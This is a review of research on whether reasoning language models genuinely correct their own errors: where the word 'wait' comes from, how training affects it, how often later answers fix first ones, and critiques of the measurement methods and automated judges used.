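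Every solution in the test was also wrong, so the results show how often the models corrected wrong answers but not how often they would spoil right ones, and can't establish a net gain. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.7 to 8.7 points with fine-tuning first, compared with 0.2 to 3.4 points without it. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B fixed only 4% of its own wrong solutions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model already solved most of these problems and had little to correct, but that doesn't explain the low rate, because the test set included only problems it had failed.

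### What DeepSeek added by hand

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained its main release, DeepSeek-R1, differently. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long solutions. To make these, they kept R1-Zero's solutions that had right answers and had human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a conversational, first-person style. They favoured reasoning that included reflection and verification.

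R1 therefore learned to reconsider its work partly from examples that DeepSeek had chosen because they showed this habit. The paper warns that the model's vivid reasoning style "primarily reflect[s] DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model too much. It describes rewards in R1's training for correct answers, format, consistent language, helpfulness and safety, but none for a successful revision.

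After the first round of fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.6% for R1-Zero at the start of its training. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the final R1 scored 79.8%, close to R1-Zero's 77.9%. A few thousand examples were enough for much of the improvement. The model learned complete solutions from these examples as well as the habit of checking them, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from reflection.

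## Where the word "wait" comes from in reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote "wait" more often as its reinforcement learning went on. This could mean that the training taught it to reconsider, but a model can also pick up the word from text it saw earlier. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word through the training histories of open models and concludes that reinforcement learning rarely introduces it, though it can make a model that already writes "wait" do so much more often or stop.

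### Counting the word

Kou and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem, mostly from MATH-500, and counted every spelling of "wait" per 1,000 generated tokens. Using a rate largely removes the effect of response length, which had made R1-Zero's word counts hard to interpret. They treat a model with fewer than 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens as lacking the word. The count includes ordinary uses, such as "wait for a bus".

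The study covers 120 endpoints, which are released or final models rather than checkpoints saved during training. The table groups the endpoints with a documented history by whether the starting model used "wait" and by the training that followed.

| Training history | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning traces, base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
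| Post-trained from a base with the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model with the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

The zero-RL group excludes released models that scored less than half their published accuracy in this evaluation or hit the length limit in at least 20% of responses. Kou and colleagues added this rule after seeing that some models had scored surprisingly low, but it hardly changes the result. The word stays absent in 17 of 18 runs with the rule and 22 of 23 without it.

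### Large gains without the word

In the 17 runs where "wait" stayed nearly absent, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. The most striking case is Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which its developers trained from Qwen2.5-32B with PPO. Its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. The prompt format accounts for part of that rise, since the base model scored as high as 50.4% with another prompt, but the trained model still scored 41 points higher than that.

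This fits the earlier account that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in the samples. The one exception, General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, shows that reinforcement learning may sometimes strengthen even a word the base model almost never writes. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. If each response were 1,000 tokens long, about one in every 27 groups of 16 responses would contain the word, so a long training run would have some chances to reinforce it. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here."

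Kou and colleagues suspect that this base had a latent habit from pretraining, because Qwen3's developers describe a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. That is plausible, but nobody outside Qwen knows whether the data included reasoning traces. Also, if hidden inheritance can explain any exception, no zero-RL run could count against the claim. And when Kou and colleagues trained the same base with their own recipe, the rate ended at only 0.03, so the base can't be the whole explanation.

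The 18 runs also start from only nine base models, eight of them Qwen models, so they amount to fewer than 18 independent tests. The largest base has 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero is far larger and has a different base, so the study doesn't establish where its "wait" came from.

A model can still check its work without writing "wait". Mistral-Small-24B, one of the 17 cases, produced 7 matches for the word in 1.5 million tokens after zero-RL, and the few genuine uses all came after the final answer. Yet Zeng and colleagues found that this model verified or backtracked in about half of its responses to harder problems.

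Kou and colleagues checked whether other phrases had replaced "wait". In their own runs from Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" had not. When a sentence opened with a word from their list of revision words, it was nearly always "however". They treat "however" as a plain connective, but it can also introduce a correction.

### The word arrives with training data

OLMo-3 provides the best evidence of which training stage introduces "wait", because the Allen Institute for AI released the model's data and many intermediate checkpoints. Throughout pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, the rate was 4.03.

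According to *Olmo 3* (2025), mid-training used 100 billion tokens. About 8% of these were thinking traces, based on adding up the sources it lists. The developers included the traces to prepare the model for later training. Some came from existing collections of reasoning by models such as QwQ and Gemini. The developers generated others with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to exercise particular skills, including backtracking and evaluation, partly because of the results of Gandhi and colleagues. Olmo 3's "RL-Zero" models skip the separate stage of fine-tuning on worked reasoning, but their base model had already been trained on billions of tokens of it.

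The timing suggests that the thinking traces supplied the word, but doesn't prove it. Mid-training also added mathematics, code and instructions, and MATH-500 accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.7%. A model that can barely attempt a problem rarely has a solution to reconsider. It looks feasible to test this directly by counting "wait" in the outputs of an intermediate version that the developers trained without the thinking traces and instruction data.

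The count also overstates how much reflection mid-training added. Human annotators judged 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 before it.

Models can also learn to write "wait" from fine-tuning on reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on such traces from the same base as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, had already found this contrast with far less data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 920 old competition problems, including the wrong solutions. The fine-tuned model used "wait" often, while the base model and DAPO-32B, a zero-RL model built on the same base, almost never did.

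The fine-tuned model also scored higher than DAPO-32B on AIME 2024 (61.2% versus 50.6%). This isn't evidence that the word "wait" helps, because the model learned from a stronger model's complete solutions.

Kou and colleagues count only one trace-trained model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, as an exception. It tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" rather than "wait", though it still writes "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. The paper gives the cut-off for this group as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, and the model's rate is below only the 0.5 cut-off.

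### Correcting errors during pretraining

Models may learn to recover from errors before they develop the habit of writing "wait". In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3. They gave the model either its own wrong solution or reasoning in which another model had planted an error, added "Wait," to the end, and let it continue. After "Wait," one partly trained model wrote "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

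Six sets of tasks and 40 checkpoints made 240 combinations. Models corrected at least one planted error in 231 of them and at least one of their own errors in 154. This standard is easy to meet, since most sets contained dozens to thousands of questions and one lucky second answer would be enough.

Accuracy after a planted error rose fairly consistently with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the tasks. For the models' own errors, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. On GSM8K, models with more pretraining compute pointed out their own errors more often (a correlation of 0.75), but the rate at which they reached the right answer rose much less consistently (0.26).

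The test of a model's own errors used only questions that every checkpoint of that size had answered wrongly. These questions were hard, which helps explain the weak results. The figures also can't establish a net gain, because there were no correct answers that the model could have changed to wrong ones.

Kou and colleagues found that the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model writes "wait" 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. So models in this family could continue a correction when someone else supplied the word, but rarely started one that way themselves. Traces may mainly teach a model when to start reconsidering, though neither study tests this directly.

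### How reinforcement learning changes an inherited word

When a model already writes "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the training recipe. The table gives uses per 1,000 tokens, except for two runs where Kou and colleagues report only the ratio.

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | Developers' RL-Zero | 5.07 | 12.68 | 2.5 |
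| OLMo-3 7B base | Kou and colleagues' GRPO, no KL penalty, 400 steps | – | – | 0.81 |
| OLMo-3 7B base | The same with a small KL penalty | – | – | 0.97 |
| MiMo-7B base | Developers' RL-Zero | 4.95 | 6.62 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-7B after fine-tuning | Developers' RL | 3.77 | 6.65 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, before RL | Developers' RL | 3.86 | 4.52 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think, before RL | Developers' RL | 4.52 | 4.23 | 0.9 |
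| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned to write "Wait," | Kou and colleagues' GRPO, 400 steps | 7.52 | 0 | 0 |

The runs in the first two rows start from the same base model. By step 400, the developers' run had already reached 1.58 times the original rate, so the shorter training doesn't explain the difference. Something in the training recipe explains it, but the runs differ in several ways and the study's results can't show which one matters.

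The abstract states that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning "barely changes" the word's frequency. That holds for OLMo-3, but the rate nearly doubled in MiMo.

Some of the growth in "wait" in OLMo-3 RL-Zero is repetition. Chains such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and sentences opening with "wait" shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem that several checkpoints solved, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, including "Wait, is that correct?" The final model wrote it 36 times in 2,764 tokens, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1," where the value was already right.

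The rate also depends on the sampling settings. At a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens and hit the length limit in 29.1% of responses. Some responses probably got stuck in loops.

For the last row of the table, Kou and colleagues took a base model that didn't use the word "wait" and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". They then applied the GRPO recipe from their other zero-RL runs. The word disappeared, with no uses in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

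The limit on response length is one possible cause of the near-disappearance of "wait". Before reinforcement learning, 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit and so received no reward, which favours shorter responses whatever words they contain. But "wait" still almost disappeared when the limit was raised. Kou and colleagues conclude that this rules out length. That is slightly too strong, because 23.3% of responses still hit the new limit at the start of training. However, that share only fell to 18.6% by the end, so pressure to finish within the limit seems unlikely to have removed nearly every "wait".

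More likely, the word didn't help the model. Fine-tuning had taught it to open sentences with "Wait," but not necessarily to find errors. By the reasoning in the previous section, a harmless word should persist, so the fact that "Wait," disappeared suggests that using it lowered the chance of a right answer. When the solutions opened with the neutral "Next," instead, reinforcement learning removed most of these openings too, but kept about 12%.

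### Testing whether "wait" signals an error

A model that writes "wait" more often might be detecting more errors, or it might be writing the word whether or not there is an error. To tell these possibilities apart, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or another revision word within two sentences.

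The hit rate H is the share of openings with an error that the model follows with the word. The false-alarm rate F is the same share for openings without one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines them into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A larger d′ means "wait" better separates errors from correct steps. A lower c means the model writes it more readily in both cases.

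For "wait" alone, the OLMo-3 base had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%, which give a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 0.46. After RL-Zero, the hit rate was 73.7% and the false-alarm rate was 25.4%, so d′ rose to 1.29 and c fell to 0.01. When Kou and colleagues counted every revision word, as they had planned, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

Training thus made "wait" more sensitive to errors, and the model also used the word more readily. Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite for sensitivity, expecting training to weaken the word's link to errors. This result is the study's best evidence that some of the extra uses reflect better error detection.

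A single "wait" is weak evidence of a mistake. If one step in ten contained an error, about 21% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong for the base model and 24% for the trained model. After training, the absence of "wait" is better evidence that a step is correct, because the model misses only 26.3% of the planted errors instead of 52.9%.

This change doesn't occur in every model. In OLMo-3.1 32B Think, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning moved c from −0.20 to −0.05 and d′ from 0.97 to 0.86, so the alarm became slightly less likely to go off and no more sensitive. Software that reads "wait" as a sign of doubt would need to be calibrated for each model.

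The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, which a model may notice more easily than its own. It also records only whether the model signaled that something was wrong, not whether it then fixed the error.

### When an automated judge counts revisions

Counting actual revisions requires reading the text, and researchers often have another language model do this. Kou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their main judge, then checked its judgments against people's. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late RL-Zero checkpoint, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the estimated share of sentences that revise something.

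| Labels from | Base | Late in RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Reinforcement learning halved the rate of revision according to the main judge's labels, but raised it about twelvefold according to the human labels. The judge's labels were nearly right for the trained model, but they marked revisions in the base model's output that weren't there.

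The main judge's overall agreement with the panel did little to reveal the problem. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for the main judge and 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b, which got the trend right. Agreement averaged over all items can look acceptable even when the errors are concentrated in one of the two groups being compared.

The human figures are rough because they come from 60 sentences. The 95% interval for the late checkpoint runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, and the annotators reached their labels by discussion, so nobody can measure how often they would have agreed independently. The direction of the change still suggests that OLMo-3 RL-Zero came to revise more as well as to write "wait" more. The labels don't record whether those revisions were improvements.

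The reversal also doesn't discredit every automated judge. GPT-4o detected almost no verification or backtracking in the Mistral-Small-24B base model, so over-counting at the start can't explain the rise that Zeng and colleagues reported. Essential AI checked its classifier against human labels on three benchmarks. When the classifier flagged a model as having pointed out an error, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it missed 24% to 39% of the cases where a model had done so. Those misses alone would make the reported rates too low, but they would distort the trend over pretraining only if the share of misses changed between checkpoints, which a single overall accuracy figure can't show.

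## What reasoning models do after their first answer

A reasoning model that writes "wait" may not change its answer, so a more direct test is to find every answer it gives within one response and check whether the later ones are better. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight models and found that later answers nearly always repeat the first. It concludes that reflection mostly confirms answers and rarely corrects them. That is true of the average reflection, but it is little evidence of how often a model recovers when its first answer is wrong.

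### Finding the answers within a response

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 responses from each model to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. The models had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters and included Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1. Another language model read each response line by line and recorded every candidate answer, meaning a value that answers the question or needs only a trivial last step to do so. They call the reasoning between one candidate and the next a reflection. A rule-based checker marked each candidate right or wrong.

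A confirmatory reflection leaves the answer unchanged, and a corrective one turns a wrong answer into a right one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. The paper reports that reasoning after the first candidate used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. (Its table of token counts gives lower shares, from about 15% to 41%.)

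Human annotators accepted about 94% of 426 extracted candidates. They judged only candidates the extractor had found, so the check doesn't show how many it missed. The extractor was also instructed to record an answer every time the model restated it, so some of the confirmatory reflections may contain no reconsideration.

### Fixes per wrong answer

An accurate model should produce mostly confirmatory reflections, because a good checker confirms right answers. Suppose a model gives five candidate answers to each of 100 problems, a first answer and four reflections, and 90 of its first answers are right. On its first reflection it fixes four of the ten wrong answers, and it never changes an answer again. Of its 400 reflections, 4 are corrective and 396 are confirmatory. The corrective share is only 1%, but the model fixed 40% of its errors and raised its accuracy from 90% to 94%. If it had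 stopped after one reflection per problem, it would have made the same corrections, and the corrective share would have been 4%.

The chance that a model fixes a wrong first answer is more useful to know. Kang and colleagues don't report it directly, but their accuracies let us calculate a lower bound by dividing the net gain by the share of first answers that were wrong. The last three columns of the table show this calculation.

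| Model | First answer, five benchmarks | Final answer | Errors removed, five benchmarks | Errors removed, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Errors removed, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 5% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 9% | 33% |
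| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 7% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 7% | 67% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 6% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 3% | 67% |

Reflection removed between 7% and 19% of the errors in first answers across the five benchmarks, and SCoRe's revisions removed 11% on MATH. The benchmarks and models differ, but the comparison suggests that a gain of two or three points is more significant than it looks when most first answers are already right.

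The last two columns probably differ in part because MATH500 problems are easier, which makes errors on them easier to fix. But some of the apparent fixes may be changes of format. AIME answers are whole numbers, while MATH500 answers can be formulas or intervals, and a checker may reject correct ones because of how they are written. The annotators judged 6% of extracted candidates to be in an unusable form, about the same as the share of first answers marked wrong on MATH500 for the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 also started from similar accuracy on MATH500 (95.2%) and AMC (96.4%), a set of competition problems with mostly plain numerical answers. Reflection raised its MATH500 score by 3.2 points and lowered its AMC score by 0.6.

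*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the checks that two open reasoning models, the original DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote after an initial answer. R1 turned only five wrong answers into right ones, each time by changing only the formatting. QwQ fixed none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong.

### Stopping at the first answer

Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without the reasoning that follows its first answer. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers as they appeared, stopped the reasoning at the first one, and had Qwen write its final answer from there. This used 29.9% fewer tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The reasoning after the first answer had removed 3.8 of 19.1 percentage points of error, about a fifth, which is close to the 19% in the table.

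On MATH500, Qwen's first answers scored 92.2% when the extractor read them from the reasoning and 94.4% when Qwen stopped reasoning there and wrote up its answer. Its full responses scored 97.4%. So 2.2 points of the 5.2-point gain may come from format or extraction, and the other 3.0 points look more like real corrections.

On AIME 2024 the results of the two methods differ in the opposite direction. Stopping at the first answer lowered the score by 4.2 points, while the gain from reflection measured by extraction was only 0.4 points. The detector may sometimes have stopped Qwen before it reached a real answer, which would make stopping look more harmful than it is.

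To limit the loss, Kang and colleagues trained a second small model to predict, from the problem alone, whether reflection was likely to help. If so, Qwen could continue to its third candidate. The combined system used 24.5% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by 2.9 points. That means about a fifth more wrong answers, which many users would not accept in order to pay a quarter less, though the paper presents the loss as modest.

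### What the count leaves out

A reasoning model's first candidate answer is very different from a first attempt in SCoRe. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 10,723 tokens before its first candidate. If it noticed and fixed a wrong step in that text, the study counts the fix as part of the first try.

Chen and colleagues give an example of such a repair from DeepSeek-R1. In the problem, one part of a triangle has an area of 288, but the coordinates R1 was using gave the whole triangle an area of 81. R1 traced the contradiction to the diagram's coordinates, which were not to scale, and started over. R1 clearly found and diagnosed an error, but the count of corrective reflections would not include this repair if it came before the first candidate answer.

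Kang and colleagues also report that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, which they take as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Qwen3-8B gave 6.9 candidate answers per response on MATH500 and 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024. But the models check harder problems in fewer, longer passages. After its first candidate, Qwen3-8B wrote 2,345 tokens on MATH500 and 3,676 on AIME 2024, and all eight models wrote more on AIME 2024.

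### Training on traces with more reflection

If reflections rarely change answers, it is unclear why training on long, reflective traces helps so much. Kang and colleagues studied this by varying the amount of reflection in the training data. They took correct responses from Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six versions of each, cut after the first through the sixth candidate answer. Qwen then completed each cut response with a final answer.

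They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of the six sets. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with one candidate answer per trace covered 6,754 problems and the set with six covered 3,405. The models trained on six candidates still scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflection for 0.3, although the models trained on six candidates wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response.

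The split was less extreme with traces from DeepSeek-R1. The advantage was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from reflection.

Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections improve first answers by showing the model several ways to solve the same problem. This is plausible, and they could test it by replacing the reflections with separate solutions of the same length. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether training can teach correction, because even the traces cut at the first candidate answer had to be correct, so the longer traces probably contained few corrections to learn from.

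A second experiment addressed this using about 6,000 problems. Each problem had one trace from Qwen3-8B that fixed a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. Five training sets mixed the two kinds of trace in different proportions. The table shows the chance that a wrong candidate answer is followed by a right one, and the final accuracy.

| Share of traces with a correction | Llama, chance of a fix per reflection | Llama, accuracy | Qwen, chance of a fix per reflection | Qwen, accuracy |
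|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Training on data with more corrections had no visible effect on how likely a model was to fix a wrong answer. This agrees with the 2024 results of fine-tuning on correction examples and has a similar limitation, because the models practised on another model's errors. Ordinary fine-tuning on a trace that contains a correction also teaches the model to write the wrong answer that comes before it. S²R avoided this by leaving failed solutions out of the loss. The null result is good evidence against simply adding corrective traces to a fine-tuning set, but weaker evidence against training correction in general.

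Reinforcement learning, too, mainly improved first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection rose by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points and the gain from reflection by 0.3. Because both models had fewer wrong first answers left to fix after training, these nearly unchanged gains mean that reflection removed a somewhat larger share of the remaining errors.

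### Asking for a diagnosis

Chen and colleagues offer one reason why checks after an answer fix so little. They sorted 277,534 steps of DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning into 17 kinds, using a language model for most of the labelling. R1's reflection steps mostly checked its work for errors. Few diagnosed why an attempt had failed or changed the strategy as a result. The automated labels agreed less often with the experts' labels for some of these rare kinds, so their exact frequency is uncertain.

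They then took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each response after its first wrong answer and prompted the model to identify the cause, consider what would have happened under other choices, and adjust its strategy. The prompt included worked examples. The models now reached the right answer in 43 cases.

This shows that the models could solve most of these problems, but not that diagnosing the failures helped. Chen and colleagues chose the cases because the model had failed, and a model will often succeed on a fresh attempt at a problem it sometimes solves. Asking for the cause of a failure also reveals to the model that it failed. Testing whether diagnosis helps would require a comparison with a plain request to try again on the same 62 problems.

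The set also contained no right answers that the models could change to wrong ones. On the AIME problems in the study, R1 was right 87% of the time. At that accuracy, a prompt that corrected 69% of wrong answers would still lower the score if it made more than about 10% of right answers wrong.

The finding may also be specific to older models. In the newer MiniMax-M2, responses with a larger share of self-checking steps were more often right, which was not the case for R1. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that later reasoning models check their work as superficially as R1 did.

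### Changes of strategy partway through

A model can also switch approaches before it reaches an answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such shifts in over a million responses. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and sampled responses at regular points during training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one. GPT-4o labelled a response as containing a shift only if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a real change of strategy.

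Shifts appeared in 6.31% of responses. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main model, responses with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for responses without one. The paper describes shifts as generally harmful.

That comparison is misleading because it mixes three very different tasks. About 83% of the responses with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy. The results for each task are more informative.

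| Task (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Responses with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, responses with a shift were less accurate. Among responses to the same problem, the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 8, so much of it arises because the model shifts more often on hard problems. The rest may have a similar cause, since the model, like R1-Zero, may reconsider mainly when its reasoning is already going badly.

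d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1, but those figures look unreliable. R1 scored about 54% on MATH-500 in responses without a shift, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 96.3% on 1,000 MATH problems. A length limit or a grading problem may have affected the lower score.

Querying the small Qwen model again after each response, with an added line saying that it needed to reconsider and think step by step, raised its accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 correct answers to wrong ones. The gain was larger where the model had been more uncertain.

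Overall, the model fixed 23% of its wrong first answers and broke 23% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose because two thirds of its first answers were wrong, which gave it more answers to fix than to break. The raw counts are therefore not good evidence of correction. By the formula for net gain, a model with the same two rates would lose accuracy if more than about half of its first answers were right. On crossword clues, where accuracy rose by only 0.45 points, the model fixed 7% of wrong answers and broke 62% of right ones.

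### Repeating a failure on an open-ended task

All of this evidence comes from problems with a single right answer. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on a task with many acceptable answers and strict rules. The models had to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people override a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

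Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing test question. Three language models judged each question, and one objection failed it. The models that wrote the questions then reflected on the ones that failed and tried again. This isn't intrinsic self-correction, because it relied on the judges' verdicts to identify the failed questions.

The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. A second try without any reflection would produce most of this gain. Questions that had already passed stayed in the count, so if each failed question had the same 23% chance on a new attempt, the total would reach about 41%. Asking a model to replace the failed questions also worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection.

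When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85.4% of the time, but a few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a match in 74.7% of cases. The excess of about 11 points is still evidence against the idea that the models had understood what went wrong. In the paper's results for individual models, reasoning models gained no more from the second round than the others, with both groups improving by about 22 points on average.

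A reflection can mention the relevant rule and still fail. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, with the justification that it was not part of the test, but it is one of the test's standard questions. On the retry, o4-mini repeated both the justification and the riddle. Checking its answer against the rule could not help while it wrongly classified the riddle as not on the test.

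### Deciding when to revise

If a model can't reliably choose which answers to revise, the system using it can choose instead. In his audit of open-weight models, Zhang compared three policies: always keep the first answer, always revise, or let a small classifier decide. The classifier, or gate, uses only information from the first response, including the model's confidence and whether the answer has a valid format. It learns from labelled examples in which revision helped or did harm. The table shows some of the results.

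| Model and benchmark | Always keep | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, BoolQ | 84.1% | 74.5% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, BoolQ | 87.7% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

In the first two rows, revising every answer lowered accuracy severely, but revising only the answers selected by a gate raised it above the starting point. In the fourth row, the gate blocked so many useful revisions that always revising was better by 6.5 points. A gate is therefore worth using only if it beats both always revising and never revising. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every gate was tested on data separate from its tuning data.

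The reasoning models in the audit appear to revise better than the previous evidence suggests. Asking for a second response raised accuracy for eight of nine models on GSM8K and six of eight on Corr2Cause, but only one of nine on BoolQ. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 48% of its wrong answers and changed only 4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

These gains may come largely from unfinished first responses. Zhang could check the full records of only one reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and 650 of its 1,319 first responses hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before the reasoning ended. The model then had to answer from whatever it had written. Qwen3-8B, in the study by Kang and colleagues, needed about 2,500 tokens to reach its first candidate answer on MATH500. Other scores in the audit also look too low for models that had finished reasoning. For example, gpt-oss-20b scored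 45.9% on GSM8K's grade-school problems in the audit, while Kang and colleagues measured 93.9% on the much harder MATH500. A model that runs out of tokens can use its second response to finish the first solution, and a higher token limit would remove most of the resulting gain.

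## Whether the written reflection changes the answer

Counting how often a model writes "wait", or how often its answer changes afterwards, can't show that the reflection had any effect, because the model may have settled on its final answer before writing the reflection. In the Octopus experiments, a model worked out the right answer, gave a wrong one and then "corrected" it. Most reflections confirm the answer already given, but that doesn't show they had no effect, since the model may have kept its answer because of the check.

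Researchers have tested whether written reflection affects a model's answer by altering the reflection, inserting errors into it, and reading the model's internal states as it writes. Their results partly conflict. Some reflection has no measurable effect on the answer, while some accompanies a real change in it.

### Removing and adding "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped models from writing reflection markers such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again". They listed the ones that QwQ-32B often used in its reasoning, then gave every token containing one of these words such a low score that the models almost never chose it.

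| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Tokens, normal | Tokens, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | 7,542 | 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 6,366 | 4,524 |
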